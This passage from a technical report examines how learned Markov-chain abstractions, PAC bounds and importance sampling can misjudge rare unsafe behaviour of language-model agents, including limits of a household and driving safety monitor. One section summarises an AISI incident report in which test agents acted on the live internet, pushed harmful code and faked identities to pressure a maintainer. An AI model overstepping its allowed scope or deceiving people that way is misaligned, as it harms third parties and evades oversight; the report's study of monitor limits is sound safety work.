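A node with exactly one visit is an exception. It adds nothing to the tolerance because the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the formula is stricter for a situation that occurred once than for one that occurred a thousand times. The test can keep such a node separate from a node with more than 3,085 visits or from another node with one visit.

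Six of the ten training sets used by Dong and colleagues contained fewer than 3,085 traces. In those sets, the distribution test could reject a merge only if both nodes had been visited exactly once. If merging depended only on the last symbol, an automaton with two clusters would have five states: a start state, one for each cluster and one for each label. All the two-cluster automata they list have five states. An automaton with ten clusters would have 13, as their automaton for parentheses does. But their automaton for IMDB reviews had 1,505 states, which means that many nodes were not merged. Nodes with a single visit could account for some of the difference.

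The choice of 64 has a fairly weak basis. Mao and colleagues prove that with any constant above 1, the algorithm finds the right structure as the number of runs goes to infinity, if the system is a Markov chain in which the next symbol always determines the next state. For finite data, they searched for the constant that gave the best trade-off between fit and size, and 64 is the upper end of most of the ranges in which the best model stayed the same. With a constant just above 1, a node would pass automatically only if it had between 2 and 17 visits.

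Suppose one run in 100,000 reaches a rare situation. With a constant of 64, the test can't separate it from a common situation with the same last symbol until the rare one has more than 3,085 visits, which would take over 300 million runs.

Common states can also merge wrongly if they differ only in a rare future, because the test compares absolute probabilities, not ratios. Suppose two otherwise identical states lead to an accident with probabilities of 10^−4 and zero. Even if we knew one state's probabilities exactly, the test would need about a trillion visits to the other to detect the difference, or about 14 billion with a constant of 1.

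The guarantee for infinitely many runs doesn't establish how many are enough in practice. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* that the guarantee holds for each property separately. They give the example of a fair coin whose learned model has a probability of heads of 1/2 + δ, where δ is small and positive. As k grows, the true probability that the share of heads in the first k tosses is at least 1/2 + δ/2 approaches 0, while the probability of the same property in the learned model approaches 1.

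### Stricter merging and what it costs

A stricter test is an obvious remedy. Mao and colleagues (2016) use one based on Hoeffding's inequality that compares the probabilities of one next symbol at a time. At one of the settings they tried, a node with n visits adds 0.83/√n to the tolerance. For 100 visits this is 0.083 instead of 4.2, so the test can separate even fairly rare states if their next steps differ clearly.

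Merging pools the data from similar states, so if the merging test is strict everywhere, the chain will have many states with only a handful of visits each. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) describes the test as controlling how much the model generalises, with a larger constant giving more merging and fewer states. Mao and colleagues found that learning a model can smooth out chance variation in the sample that affects direct counting, though learning was sometimes less accurate.

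It may be better to be strict about merging states only where safety depends on it. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), a paper on a software library for learning automata, shows how to do this for a car alarm. The number of door and lock actions so far determines whether the door is open and whether the car is locked. The user writes a rule that two states are compatible only if they agree on these facts, and the algorithm applies it alongside the statistical test. For the stove agent, a similar rule could forbid merging states where the stove is on with states where it is off. Such a rule works with any amount of data, but someone has to know in advance which facts matter.

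Merging states doesn't always change the overall unsafe probability. If every recorded run ends in a state labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and the transition probabilities are estimated from plain counts, then the counts into and out of each merged state still balance. The chain's probability of ever reaching "unsafe" is therefore exactly the share of recorded runs that ended there, however coarse the merging. For this query, the chain adds nothing to the raw frequency, and it gives zero if no recorded run was unsafe.

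Merging two situations into one state can badly distort the estimated risk in the middle of a run, even when the overall rate of unsafe runs stays right. Suppose 100 out of 10,100 runs pass through a rare situation and half of those end unsafe, while all other runs pass through a common situation and end safely. If the two situations merge, the chain assigns both an unsafe probability of 50 in 10,100, or about 0.5%. This matches the overall rate, but a monitor that relies on the chain would report 0.5% in the rare situation, where the risk is 50%.

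### Transitions that nobody has seen

Plain counting assigns a positive probability only to transitions that occur in the recorded runs, so a dangerous transition missing from the data gets a probability of zero. Du, Xie and colleagues, for example, include a transition between two abstract states in their abstraction only if they observed at least one concrete transition between those states.

Add-one smoothing avoids zero estimates by adding one to the count of each permitted transition. In the household agent of Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, one state had 184 recorded transitions. If four successors are permitted and one of them never occurred, smoothing gives it a probability of 1/(184 + 4), or 0.53%. If its true probability is one in a million, this estimate is about 5,300 times too high. Plain counting underestimates the probability as zero, which multiplying by a correction factor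 can't fix.

When smoothing overstates a risk, the excess accumulates over a run. If a run passes through 100 such states, each with an unseen transition to "unsafe" at 0.53%, the chain predicts that 41% of runs will end unsafe even though nobody has recorded one. The result also depends on how many successors the engineer permits. Ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 possible states. If the engineer permits all of them as successors and only three have occurred, smoothing gives about 85% of the probability to unseen transitions.

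An engineer could instead add a thousandth of a transition for each permitted successor. In the case with four successors, the unseen one would then get a probability of about 0.0005%. Both choices use the same 184 transitions, which include no example of the dangerous one, so the roughly 1,000-fold difference in probability comes entirely from the engineer's assumption.

Mao and colleagues argue that wrongly inferring a zero probability can support a false safety claim, whereas replacing a true zero with a positive probability usually errs on the safe side. They therefore score their learned models with KL divergence, which penalizes false zeros infinitely.

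Directed testing can find some of the missing transitions. Du, Xie and colleagues altered audio recordings, for example by adding noise or changing the volume, and kept the versions that took the speech recogniser through states or transitions that earlier tests had not covered. This can show that a transition is possible, but not how probable it is in ordinary use, because the altered recordings are not a random sample of what users say.

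### A trigger that the abstraction forgets

An abstraction can also contain every relevant transition with the right probability and still give the wrong probability for a whole trajectory. Suppose the stove agent receives two reminders to check the stove during every dinner. In one dinner in 1,000, a faulty update makes it ignore both, and in all others it responds to both. The abstraction records how the agent responds to each reminder, but it has only one state, "cooking", between them.

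| Quantity | Network | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ignoring the first reminder | 10^−3 | 10^−3 |
| Probability of ignoring the second reminder | 10^−3 | 10^−3 |
| Probability of ignoring both | 10^−3 | 10^−6 |
| Probability of ignoring the second after ignoring the first | 1 | 10^−3 |

The model checker multiplies the two single-step probabilities, because nothing in the state "cooking" connects them. In a million dinners the agent would ignore both reminders about 1,000 times, but the abstraction predicts only one such dinner. A test of the rate at each step would find no error. Scores over the whole trajectory would also look good, with a KL divergence of 0.0079 nats and a total variation distance of 0.002.

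In the last row of the table, the agent has ignored the first reminder and is certain to ignore the second, but the chain still gives this a probability of one in 1,000. A monitor using the chain and set to intervene at a risk of 1% would do nothing. The chain understates the risk only after the trigger, when an intervention would be useful.

AAlergia starts from complete prefixes, so its tree distinguishes the two histories, but merging can remove the distinction. In a million recorded dinners, the node for "cooking after an ignored reminder" has about 1,000 visits. With a constant of 64, the tolerance is more than 1.6, so the algorithm merges this node with the node for a normal dinner if both have the same last symbol, even though their futures are completely different. With a constant of 1, the tolerance would be about 0.21, and the algorithm would keep them separate.

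A dice game in the 2011 paper gives a milder example of lost history. In craps, the first roll wins, loses, or sets a number called the point. If it sets a point, the player keeps rolling until either the point comes up again, which wins, or a seven comes up, which loses. Mao and colleagues recorded only "start", "point", "won" and "lost", because they wanted the probability of winning within a given number of rolls. The true chance of winning is 33% after a point of 4 or 10, 40% after 5 or 9, and 45% after 6 or 8. The model they learned from 65 games gives about 36% for every point. The error is small because the true chances are similar. But the example shows that predicates taken from a safety property may not be enough, since the value of the point affects the probability of winning even though it is not part of the property.

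### Adding memory and splitting by risk

The simplest fix for the forgotten trigger is to add a flag to the state for "has ignored a reminder". The abstraction then distinguishes cooking after an ignored reminder from cooking without one, and gives the correct joint probability of 10^−3. If the engineer instead adds only a final state for "ignored both", counting will give the correct overall probability, but the monitor will still report a risk of one in 1,000 after the first ignored reminder.

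A more general approach is to include the last few states in each new state. The engineer then doesn't have to know which facts matter, but the table grows quickly. With ten situations, remembering the last three gives up to 1,000 states. Remembering three would also fail here if more than three steps separated the two reminders. A flag that stays on until the end of dinner works for any gap and at most doubles the number of states, but the engineer has to think of it beforehand.

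An algorithm can also look for the distinction by comparing the futures of situations that share a state. *Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) does something close to this for the robustness of recurrent networks, meaning the probability that a random change to one input element leaves the output the same. It builds an abstraction that predicts robustness and compares the predictions with estimates from randomly altered inputs. Where the two differ by more than a threshold, it splits the state and rebuilds the model. On networks that classify news titles, detect toxic comments and judge sentiment, this produced accurate models at most half the size of those from random splitting.

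An engineer could apply the same procedure to the probability of reaching an unsafe state. They would restart the agent many times from each of several concrete situations inside "cooking", and split the state if some led to danger much more often than others. This would reveal the difference between the two kinds of cooking if the sample included both. But only one situation in 1,000 follows an ignored reminder, so a random sample of 100 would have less than a 10% chance of including one.

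### Sampling the seldom-visited states

If rare states have too few visits, the engineer can arrange for more. In *Improving Probability Estimation Through Active Probabilistic Model Learning* (2017), Wang, Chen, Sun and Qin consider systems in which every run is slow and expensive, but the user can set the initial configuration. They study how to choose it to get a better estimate from fewer runs. They evaluate their method on benchmark models, randomly generated models and a real water treatment system.

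This can save many runs in the stove chain. Only one dinner in 20 reaches "away", and the agent then overstays with probability 0.01. In 2,000 ordinary dinners, we would expect one unsafe run, which is too few for a useful estimate. If we instead run 1,000 ordinary dinners and start another 1,000 with the agent already away from a lit stove, we would expect about 50 visits to "away" in the first group and about ten unsafe runs in the second. Multiplying the two estimated probabilities, 0.05 and 0.01, gives 0.0005, with a typical relative error of about a third. We have to estimate how often the agent leaves the kitchen from the ordinary dinners alone, because the others start with the agent already away.

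Active learning was already in use in this field by 2012, when Chen and Nielsen, in *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes for System Verification*, applied it to models that leave some choices open. Babaee, Ganesh and Sedwards (2019), in *Accelerated Learning of Predictive Runtime Monitors for Rare Failure*, worked on learning monitors for rare failures, which is closer to the stove monitor's task.

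Starting a run in a rare state requires a concrete situation, and the abstraction doesn't specify which one. In ordinary dinners, the agent might leave the kitchen because of an urgent request that also distracts it from the stove. If the test runs place it in another room with nothing else to do, the estimated probability of overstaying could be 0.001 when the true figure is 0.01. More test runs would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. Restarting from recorded situations, with the agent's full history restored, avoids this problem as long as the recordings include the different ways the agent comes to be away.

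## How much data does a claim about a rare trajectory need?

An engineer can estimate P(B) without an abstraction by running the network many times and counting the unsafe runs. The number of runs needed is a useful benchmark, because an abstraction built from recorded runs depends on the same kind of evidence. For rare trajectories, that number is large even when the engineer wants only an upper limit on P(B) and never sees an unsafe run.

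### Clean runs and the rule of three

If each run ends unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n runs are safe is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, since a larger p would make a clean record very surprising. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and ln 20 is almost exactly 3, so

upper bound ≈ 3/n

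By the rule of three, showing that P(B) is below 10^−5 takes about 300,000 clean runs. At ten minutes per run, that is 5.7 years on one machine, or three weeks on a hundred. If a model checker computes a Q(B) of 10^−8, as in the constructed example above, confirming that P(B) is that low would take about 300 million clean runs of the network.

The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two. A test plan that allows one failure therefore needs about 474,000 runs to support a limit of 10^−5.

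An agent also needs a failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 5 × 10^−6, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. At 10^−6, the chance is 74%.

The rule assumes independent runs. Suppose an engineer collects the 300,000 runs by giving the agent 3,000 different tasks 100 times each. If the task alone determines whether a run ends unsafe, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Real agents lie somewhere between this case and full independence.

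The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they recognise only 80% of unsafe runs, n runs with no recorded failures give a bound of 3/(0.8n), so reaching the limit of 10^−5 takes 375,000 runs.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a case in 2026 that involves all of these problems. To compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack, it ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst run, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and then invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

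Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. Even if all 122 runs had been clean, the upper bound on the rate would have been 2.4%, or about one run in 41.

Rates differ widely between the models in the pooled figure. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore accounts for nine of the ten runs with such actions. That is 21% of its 43 runs, with an interval from 10% to 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for the other one, out of 35 runs. The remaining five models had none in 44 runs combined, which gives an upper bound of 6.6% on their pooled rate.

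These rates come from unusual test conditions. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block misuse. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt misled the agent into believing that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI adds that the agents sometimes behaved this way even with the right instructions, and that it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

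The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The interval from 4.0% to 14.6% assumes independence, so it is probably too narrow, but the published counts are not enough to tell by how much.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Staff then reviewed every run with automated scanning and expert analysis. A count made on 27 July would probably have recorded no unsanctioned runs.

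### Absolute and relative error

If there are failures, or if the engineer wants an estimate and not only a limit, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs. To estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, apply this formula to the share of a Markov chain's runs that satisfy a given property. An error of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 185 runs. An error of 10^−4 at the same confidence requires about 1.8 × 10^8, because making the error 1,000 times smaller takes a million times as many runs.

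Hoeffding's inequality holds for every probability, including those near one half, where the number of failures varies most from sample to sample. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use a refined bound for their household monitor that takes account of the observed frequency p̂:

n ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) × [1/4 − (|1/2 − p̂| − 2ε/3)²]

If no run fails, this requires about 49,000 runs for an error of 10^−4, much closer to the 30,000 that the rule of three gives for the same limit.

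A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee states that an estimate is probably within a chosen error of the true value. The error is usually absolute, which makes these guarantees easy to misread when events are rare. The stove agent's unsafe probability is 0.0005, so a guess of zero, made without running any tests, would be well within an error of 0.1. A guarantee with that error therefore adds nothing to the guess.

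If a sample contains k failures, the estimated failure probability has a typical relative error of about 1/√k. Estimating the probability to within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence takes about 384 failures, or about 384/p runs if each run fails with probability p. Estimating it to within 50% with the same confidence takes about 15 failures.

| Probability p | Clean runs needed to show that P(B) is below p | Runs needed to estimate p to within 10% of its value | Runs from Hoeffding's inequality for an absolute error of p |
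|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 300 | 38,000 | 18,000 |
| 10^−3 | 3,000 | 380,000 | 1.8 million |
| 10^−4 | 30,000 | 3.8 million | 180 million |
| 10^−5 | 300,000 | 38 million | 18 billion |

The sample sizes in the second column are enough for a safety limit. An engineer who wants to check whether an abstraction's Q(B) is accurate in relative terms needs sample sizes closer to those in the third. The Hoeffding sample sizes in the fourth column grow with the square of 1/p, so Hoeffding's inequality, though correct, is a poor planning tool for rare events.

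### How errors spread through a learned chain

A learned chain does not by itself reduce the number of runs needed for a given error. With plain counting, its probability of ever reaching "unsafe" equals the share of recorded runs that ended there, as the previous section explained. For one reachability query chosen in advance, 185 runs therefore guarantee an error of at most 0.1, however many states the chain has.

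Engineers often also want to query a chain from any state, or to ask questions that nobody had thought of when collecting the data. A guarantee for all such queries has to limit the error in every row of the transition table and how much those errors can grow as the model checker combines them.

A small error in a transition probability can cause a large error in the estimated probability of an unsafe run. Suppose an agent waits for a job to finish. At each step the job ends safely with probability 10^−5, ends unsafely with probability 10^−5, and otherwise continues, so half of all runs end unsafely. If the learned table has 10^−6 for the unsafe transition and 10^−5 for the safe one, an error of 0.000009 in one entry reduces the estimated probability of an unsafe ending from 50% to 9%. If the recorded runs contain no unsafe transition and the engineer doesn't smooth the counts, the estimate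 falls to zero.

Limiting the number of steps limits how far this error can grow. If no row of the table has a total variation error above t, the probability of reaching "unsafe" within H steps is wrong by at most H × t. For 100 steps and a permitted error of 10^−4, t can be at most 10^−6. A state with two successors then needs about 1.8 × 10^12 visits by Hoeffding's inequality. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because this calculation assumes every step adds the largest possible error in the same direction.

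Without a step limit, the growth depends on how long a run can remain undecided. Consider the states from which the unsafe outcome is possible but not certain. For each one, compute the probability of leaving this undecided group within ℓ steps, where ℓ is the smallest number of steps that makes this probability positive for all of them. Let c be the lowest of these probabilities. If the absolute errors in each row add up to at most η, the error in the reachability probability is at most

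(ℓ / c) × η

The conditioning number is the largest value of ℓ/c over all possible target sets, not only the unsafe one. In the stove chain, the undecided states are "attended" and "away". At each step, a run leaves this pair of states with probability 0.19 from "attended" and probability 1 from "away", so ℓ is 1, c is 0.19, and the conditioning number is about 5.3. In the waiting example, c is 0.00002 and the conditioning number is 50,000. The row errors in that example add up to 0.000018, so the bound on the error is 0.9, while the actual error is 0.41.

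Each row has to be more accurate by a factor equal to the conditioning number, so the required visits to each state grow with the square of that factor. The stove chain would need about 28 times as many visits as a chain with a conditioning number of 1, and the waiting example would need 2.5 billion times as many.

### The transition that has to be possible

Data alone can't provide a guarantee of this kind, because a transition that nobody has seen might still be possible. The engineer also has to know either the full list of possible transitions, which smoothing requires too, or a positive lower bound, p_min, on their probabilities.

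Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, show how the second option works. Their algorithm has to decide when a run has entered a group of states that it can never leave. If a state in the group has an exit, the exit's probability is at least p_min, so the chance of missing it in n visits is at most (1 − p_min)^n. This is the same formula as for clean runs, except that n counts visits to one state. With a p_min of 10^−5, the algorithm needs about 300,000 visits to the state for 95% confidence. The stove agent is away from a lit stove in only one dinner in 20, so collecting that many visits to the state "away" would take about six million dinners.

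Ashok and colleagues also have to divide the permitted chance of error among all the transitions in the model, because an error in any of them could invalidate the result. They don't know how many successors each state has, so they use the upper bound of 1/p_min. For a chain with four states, dividing the chance of error this way raises the requirement from 300,000 visits to about 1.6 million.

The value of p_min has to come from outside the data. If an engineer assumes it is 10^−4 and makes 30,000 visits, but the dangerous transition has a probability of 10^−6, there is a 97% chance that the transition will never appear. The calculation would still give 95% confidence. In a chemical model the lowest reaction rate may be known, and in a program written for a model checker the smallest probability is in the source code. For a language-model agent, it's hard to see where a credible p_min would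 come from.

Ashok and colleagues tested their method on 16 combinations of models and properties. Most of the models leave some choices open, which makes them harder to analyze than plain Markov chains. When the algorithm was given only p_min, 30 minutes of computation produced an interval narrower than 0.1 in six cases. In five cases the interval still ran from 0 to 1, so it gave no information. The narrowest interval, for a model with seven states, was 0.0017 wide, which is still more than three times the stove agent's entire risk. When the algorithm was also given the number of successors of each state, every interval was narrower than 0.1, and all but one were narrower than 0.01.

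Perez and colleagues avoid p_min by asking for a different quantity, the time within which a run has almost certainly shown its long-run behaviour. For a Markov chain, they define this as the number of steps in which a run visits every state of some inescapable group at least twice, with probability 1 − ε. If the user knows only p_min and the number of states |S|, they prove that the time is at most

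2 × |S| × ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|)

For the stove chain, with four states, a p_min of 0.01 and an ε of 0.05, the bound is about three billion steps, but 95% of runs settle within 15. The bound is valid but almost useless here, because it must also hold for chains in which a run has to make the rarest transition four times in a row.

No method can learn every row of a transition table accurately unless the rarest state occurs often enough in the data, so the dependence on rarity is not just a weakness of these algorithms. In *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on how long a single sequence of states must be to learn the whole table. The bounds depend on how quickly the chain forgets its starting point and on the share of time it spends in its least-visited state.

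In *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) also derive guarantees by sampling, for systems with open choices and unknown transition probabilities. An earlier version of their method required a value for p_min and the number of states. Ashok and colleagues calculated that this version would need more than a billion steps before its first update on a small example with a 50% probability of success. The method Ashok and colleagues developed could place the same probability between about 0.45 and 0.55 after 500 samples. Brázdil and colleagues present their result mainly as a proof that such guarantees are possible. They leave better handling of rare events to future work, suggesting importance sampling as one approach.

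### The guarantees and the evidence for ProbGuard

The household monitor from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues shows how these requirements compare with the data in an actual study. They tested it in a household simulator with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, and in a driving simulator with Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks and hand-written rules but contains no language model.

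The abstract states for driving include details such as speed, the colour of the traffic light and the distance to other vehicles. Some traffic laws set deadlines. For example, a car approaching a stop line on a yellow light has to stop within ten seconds. The researchers add a countdown to the state, so that a missed deadline becomes an unsafe state that an ordinary reachability query can find. This is a form of the added memory discussed in the previous section, and it works because the law specifies what to remember.

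They built each chain from 30 recorded runs per driving scenario or household task. They also calculated how many runs a PAC guarantee would need for an absolute error of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

| Setting | Conditioning number | Runs required | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, with smoothing | 1 to 481 | 530 to 100,000 | 30 |
| Driving, with plain counts | 10^7 to 10^8 (measured with smoothing) | 185 to 1,016 | 30 |

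The driving chains have very large conditioning numbers because the car stays in the same abstract state with a probability above 99.9% per step, and transitions between states have probabilities below 10^−5. With a conditioning number of 10^7, the formula multiplies the required number of visits to each state by about 10^14. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore gave up the guarantee for all properties and used plain counts, which give a guarantee only for the query that the monitor runs. They acknowledge that this method assumes an unobserved transition has zero probability.

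The household requirement may be an underestimate. At a conditioning number of 481, the formula multiplies the visits to each state by about 280,000, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 100,000 runs.

The researchers acknowledge using fewer runs than any of these bounds require. They wanted to see whether the monitor gives useful warnings with a realistic amount of data, and in some respects it does. In each of seven driving scenarios that ended in a violation, it raised an alarm beforehand. With the threshold for the probability of staying safe set at 0.3, the longest lead time was 15.84 seconds, but in three scenarios it was less than a second. With the threshold at 0.7, the longest lead time was 38.66 seconds.

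On driving runs that stayed safe, the false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, so the setting that gave the longest warnings also flagged every safe run. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strictness of the higher thresholds and partly to estimation error. At 0.3, the monitor raises an alarm only when the chain's estimated risk exceeds 70%. A monitor for rare accidents would have to respond to much smaller risks, perhaps 1%, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.99. At that threshold, these chains would also have flagged every safe run, because any estimated probability of safety below 0.7 is also below 0.99.

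The chains' probabilities are also less precise than they look. In one left-turn scenario, the chain gives a collision risk of 47.15% for a slow-moving car with a clear road ahead and 56.78% when a vehicle with priority is present. The researchers call such estimates well calibrated. But a proportion near one half estimated from 30 independent runs has a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so 30 runs are too few to establish a difference of about ten points.

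In the household tasks, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases without the monitor and completed 59.38% of its tasks. When the monitor used a threshold of 0.9 and halted the agent at every alarm, the unsafe rate fell to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of tasks. When the monitor instead added a warning to the agent's prompt, the unsafe rate was 14.07%, still much lower than without the monitor, and the agent completed 47.74% of tasks.

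None of this tests the monitor on rare trajectories. At an unsafe rate of 40.63%, 30 runs contain about 12 unsafe ones, which is enough to learn roughly how they come about. At a rate of 10^−5, the chance that 30 runs include an unsafe one is 0.03%. If all 30 runs are safe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the unsafe rate is 9.5%.

Even the full number of runs would not be enough to support a rare-event claim. With a guaranteed error of at most 0.1, an estimate near 40% would put the true rate roughly between 30% and 50%, which is informative. But if the learned chain put the stove agent's risk at 0.05%, the true risk could be as high as 10.05%, about 200 times the estimate. The guarantee also applies only to the mix of inputs that produced the recorded runs. The learning algorithm samples inputs uniformly by default, so an estimate within the guaranteed error could still be wrong for the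 requests customers actually make.

Finally, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover errors from an inadequate abstraction. Their proof assumes that the agent's behaviour is a Markov chain over the chosen states, and it bounds only the error in estimating that chain's probabilities. The agent from the previous section that sometimes ignores both reminders breaks this assumption. Recording more dinners would only bring the chain's estimated probability of ignoring the second reminder closer to 0.001, but the true probability is 1 once the agent has ignored the first.

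## Can importance sampling measure the error on rare trajectories?

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by changing the network's choice probabilities so that unsafe runs become common, then weighting each unsafe run to correct for the change. Because the runs come from the network, the result estimates P(B), which the engineer can compare with the Q(B) from the model checker. The method works very well for routes to failure that the changed distribution makes likely, but when there is a route that nobody thought of, the estimate can be wrong and still have a narrow confidence interval.

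### Weights that correct for the change

Let G be the proposal distribution, the altered distribution over trajectories from which the engineer draws runs. The weight of a trajectory τ is w(τ) = P(τ)/G(τ), so a run that the proposal makes 100 times as likely has a weight of 1/100. After n runs from G, the estimate is

(1/n) × (sum of w(τ) over the unsafe runs)

On average, one run contributes the sum of G(τ) × P(τ)/G(τ) over all unsafe trajectories. G cancels, leaving P(B). The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as every unsafe trajectory the network can produce has positive probability under G.

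The variance of the estimate is

(E[w² × 1_B] − P(B)²) / n

where 1_B is 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, and E is the average over runs from G. The relative error is the square root of this variance divided by P(B). With ordinary sampling, G is the same as P and the relative error is again about 1/√k, where k is the expected number of failures, n × P(B).

The best proposal generates only unsafe trajectories, in the same proportions as the network would, so that G(τ) = P(τ)/P(B) for each of them. Every weight then equals P(B), the variance is zero, and a single sample gives the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing P(B), but it is the ideal to aim for. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012), in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, say that a good proposal has to produce unsafe trajectories often and produce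 the different kinds in roughly their natural proportions. A proposal that generates the same unsafe trajectory every time meets the first requirement, but its estimate can still be far from P(B).

### Using the abstraction as a guide

A Markov abstraction can supply an approximation to the ideal proposal. Let v(z) be the model checker's probability of reaching the unsafe state from abstract state z, and let p(x, z) be the network's own probability of moving from x to z. The tilted probability of that step is

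g(x, z) = p(x, z) × v(z) / Σ p(x, z′) × v(z′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states z′. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, use this formula to simulate highly reliable systems, and note that the variance would be zero if v were exact.

In the stove chain, v is 0.0005 for "attended", 0.01 for "away", 0 for "off" and 1 for "unsafe". From "attended", the tilted agent stays with probability 0.80, leaves with probability 0.20 and never turns the stove off. Once away, it always overstays. Every simulated dinner therefore ends unsafe and has weight (0.01/0.20) × (0.01/1) = 0.0005.

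One run of the same calculation is enough to detect the ten-thousandfold error from earlier, where the agent overstays with probability 0.002 but the abstraction's table has 0.0000002. That error added only 0.0008 nats to the average score. The tilted probabilities are the same as before, because only the relative sizes of v matter. But the weight uses the network's own probability of 0.002, so it is 0.05 × 0.002, or 10^−4, while the computed Q(B) is 10^−8.

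To find such errors, the engineer has to run the network itself, because sampling from the abstraction would only reproduce Q(B). The engineer also needs the network's probability for each choice it makes. A language model provides a probability for every token, which is enough if the agent picks from a short menu of actions. If the agent writes free text, an abstract step such as "leaves the kitchen" covers too many possible texts to add up their probabilities. The engineer can instead alter the model that writes the text and calculate the weight from the probabilities of the exact text under the original and altered models. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the weight if the engineer leaves them unchanged.

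A real proposal will be rougher than this. Suppose a fire requires three mistakes in a row: the agent leaves the lit stove, ignores a reminder and ignores the smoke alarm. Each mistake has a probability of 0.02 given the previous one, so P(B) is 8 × 10^−6. If the proposal raises each probability to 0.5, one run in eight ends in a fire, and each fire has a weight of (0.02/0.5)³, or 0.000064. Estimating P(B) with a relative standard error of 10% then takes 700 runs instead of 12.5 million ordinary ones.

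If the network's true probabilities were 0.06 where the abstraction's table has 0.02, the same 700 runs would give an estimate of about 0.000216, which is 27 times Q(B). So even a rough proposal can reveal large errors on the routes it samples often.

### A route that the abstraction lacks

Now suppose that in one dinner in 50,000, the agent first lights the wrong ring, under a pan of oil that later catches fire. The abstraction records only the ring the agent was supposed to use, so it puts this situation in the state "off", where the predicted risk is zero. This second route to a fire has probability 2 × 10^−5, which brings P(B) to 2.8 × 10^−5, while Q(B) is still 8 × 10^−6.

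The proposal raises the probabilities of the three mistakes and changes nothing else. With probability 98.6%, none of the 700 runs includes the wrong ring, and the estimate is about 8 × 10^−6, with a 95% interval from about 6.4 × 10^−6 to 9.6 × 10^−6. This estimate agrees with Q(B), but the true probability is 3.5 times as high and 25 standard errors above it. In the remaining 1.4% of cases, a wrong-ring run usually appears once, with a weight of 1, and raises the estimate to about 0.0014, or 51 times the true probability. The estimate is still correct on average, but an engineer who runs the test once will almost certainly conclude that the abstraction is accurate.

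Following the tilting formula exactly makes this worse. Because v is zero for "off", the proposal never lights the wrong ring. Every simulated dinner ends in a fire by the known route with a weight of almost exactly 8 × 10^−6, so the interval has almost no width and extra runs can't correct the estimate. A proposal built entirely from the abstraction can test the probabilities of the routes in the abstraction, but it can't find other routes.

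*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates the probability of rare failures in language-model outputs, calls this problem under-coverage. It seeks a proposal that makes all failing trajectories more likely by similar factors. An earlier paper, *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent markov chains*, shows the same effect in a simulation where most of the sampled averages fall near one threshold and a few "rogue" trajectories fall beyond another. Standard importance sampling gives tight but inconsistent intervals in this simulation because a typical sample contains no rogue trajectories.

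*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 comparison of verification tools that also produced a wrong answer with a narrow interval. One task was to estimate the probability that a queue reaches a length of six within a time limit, whose true value is 9.0 × 10^−8. The table gives two tools' estimates and 95% intervals, in units of 10^−8.

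| Running time | DFTRES (importance sampling) | MODES (importance splitting, explained below) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.94 ± 0.3 | 8.1 ± 2 |
| 5 minutes | 0.86 ± 0.1 | 9.2 ± 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 9.0 ± 0.4 |
| 30 minutes | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 9.1 ± 0.3 |

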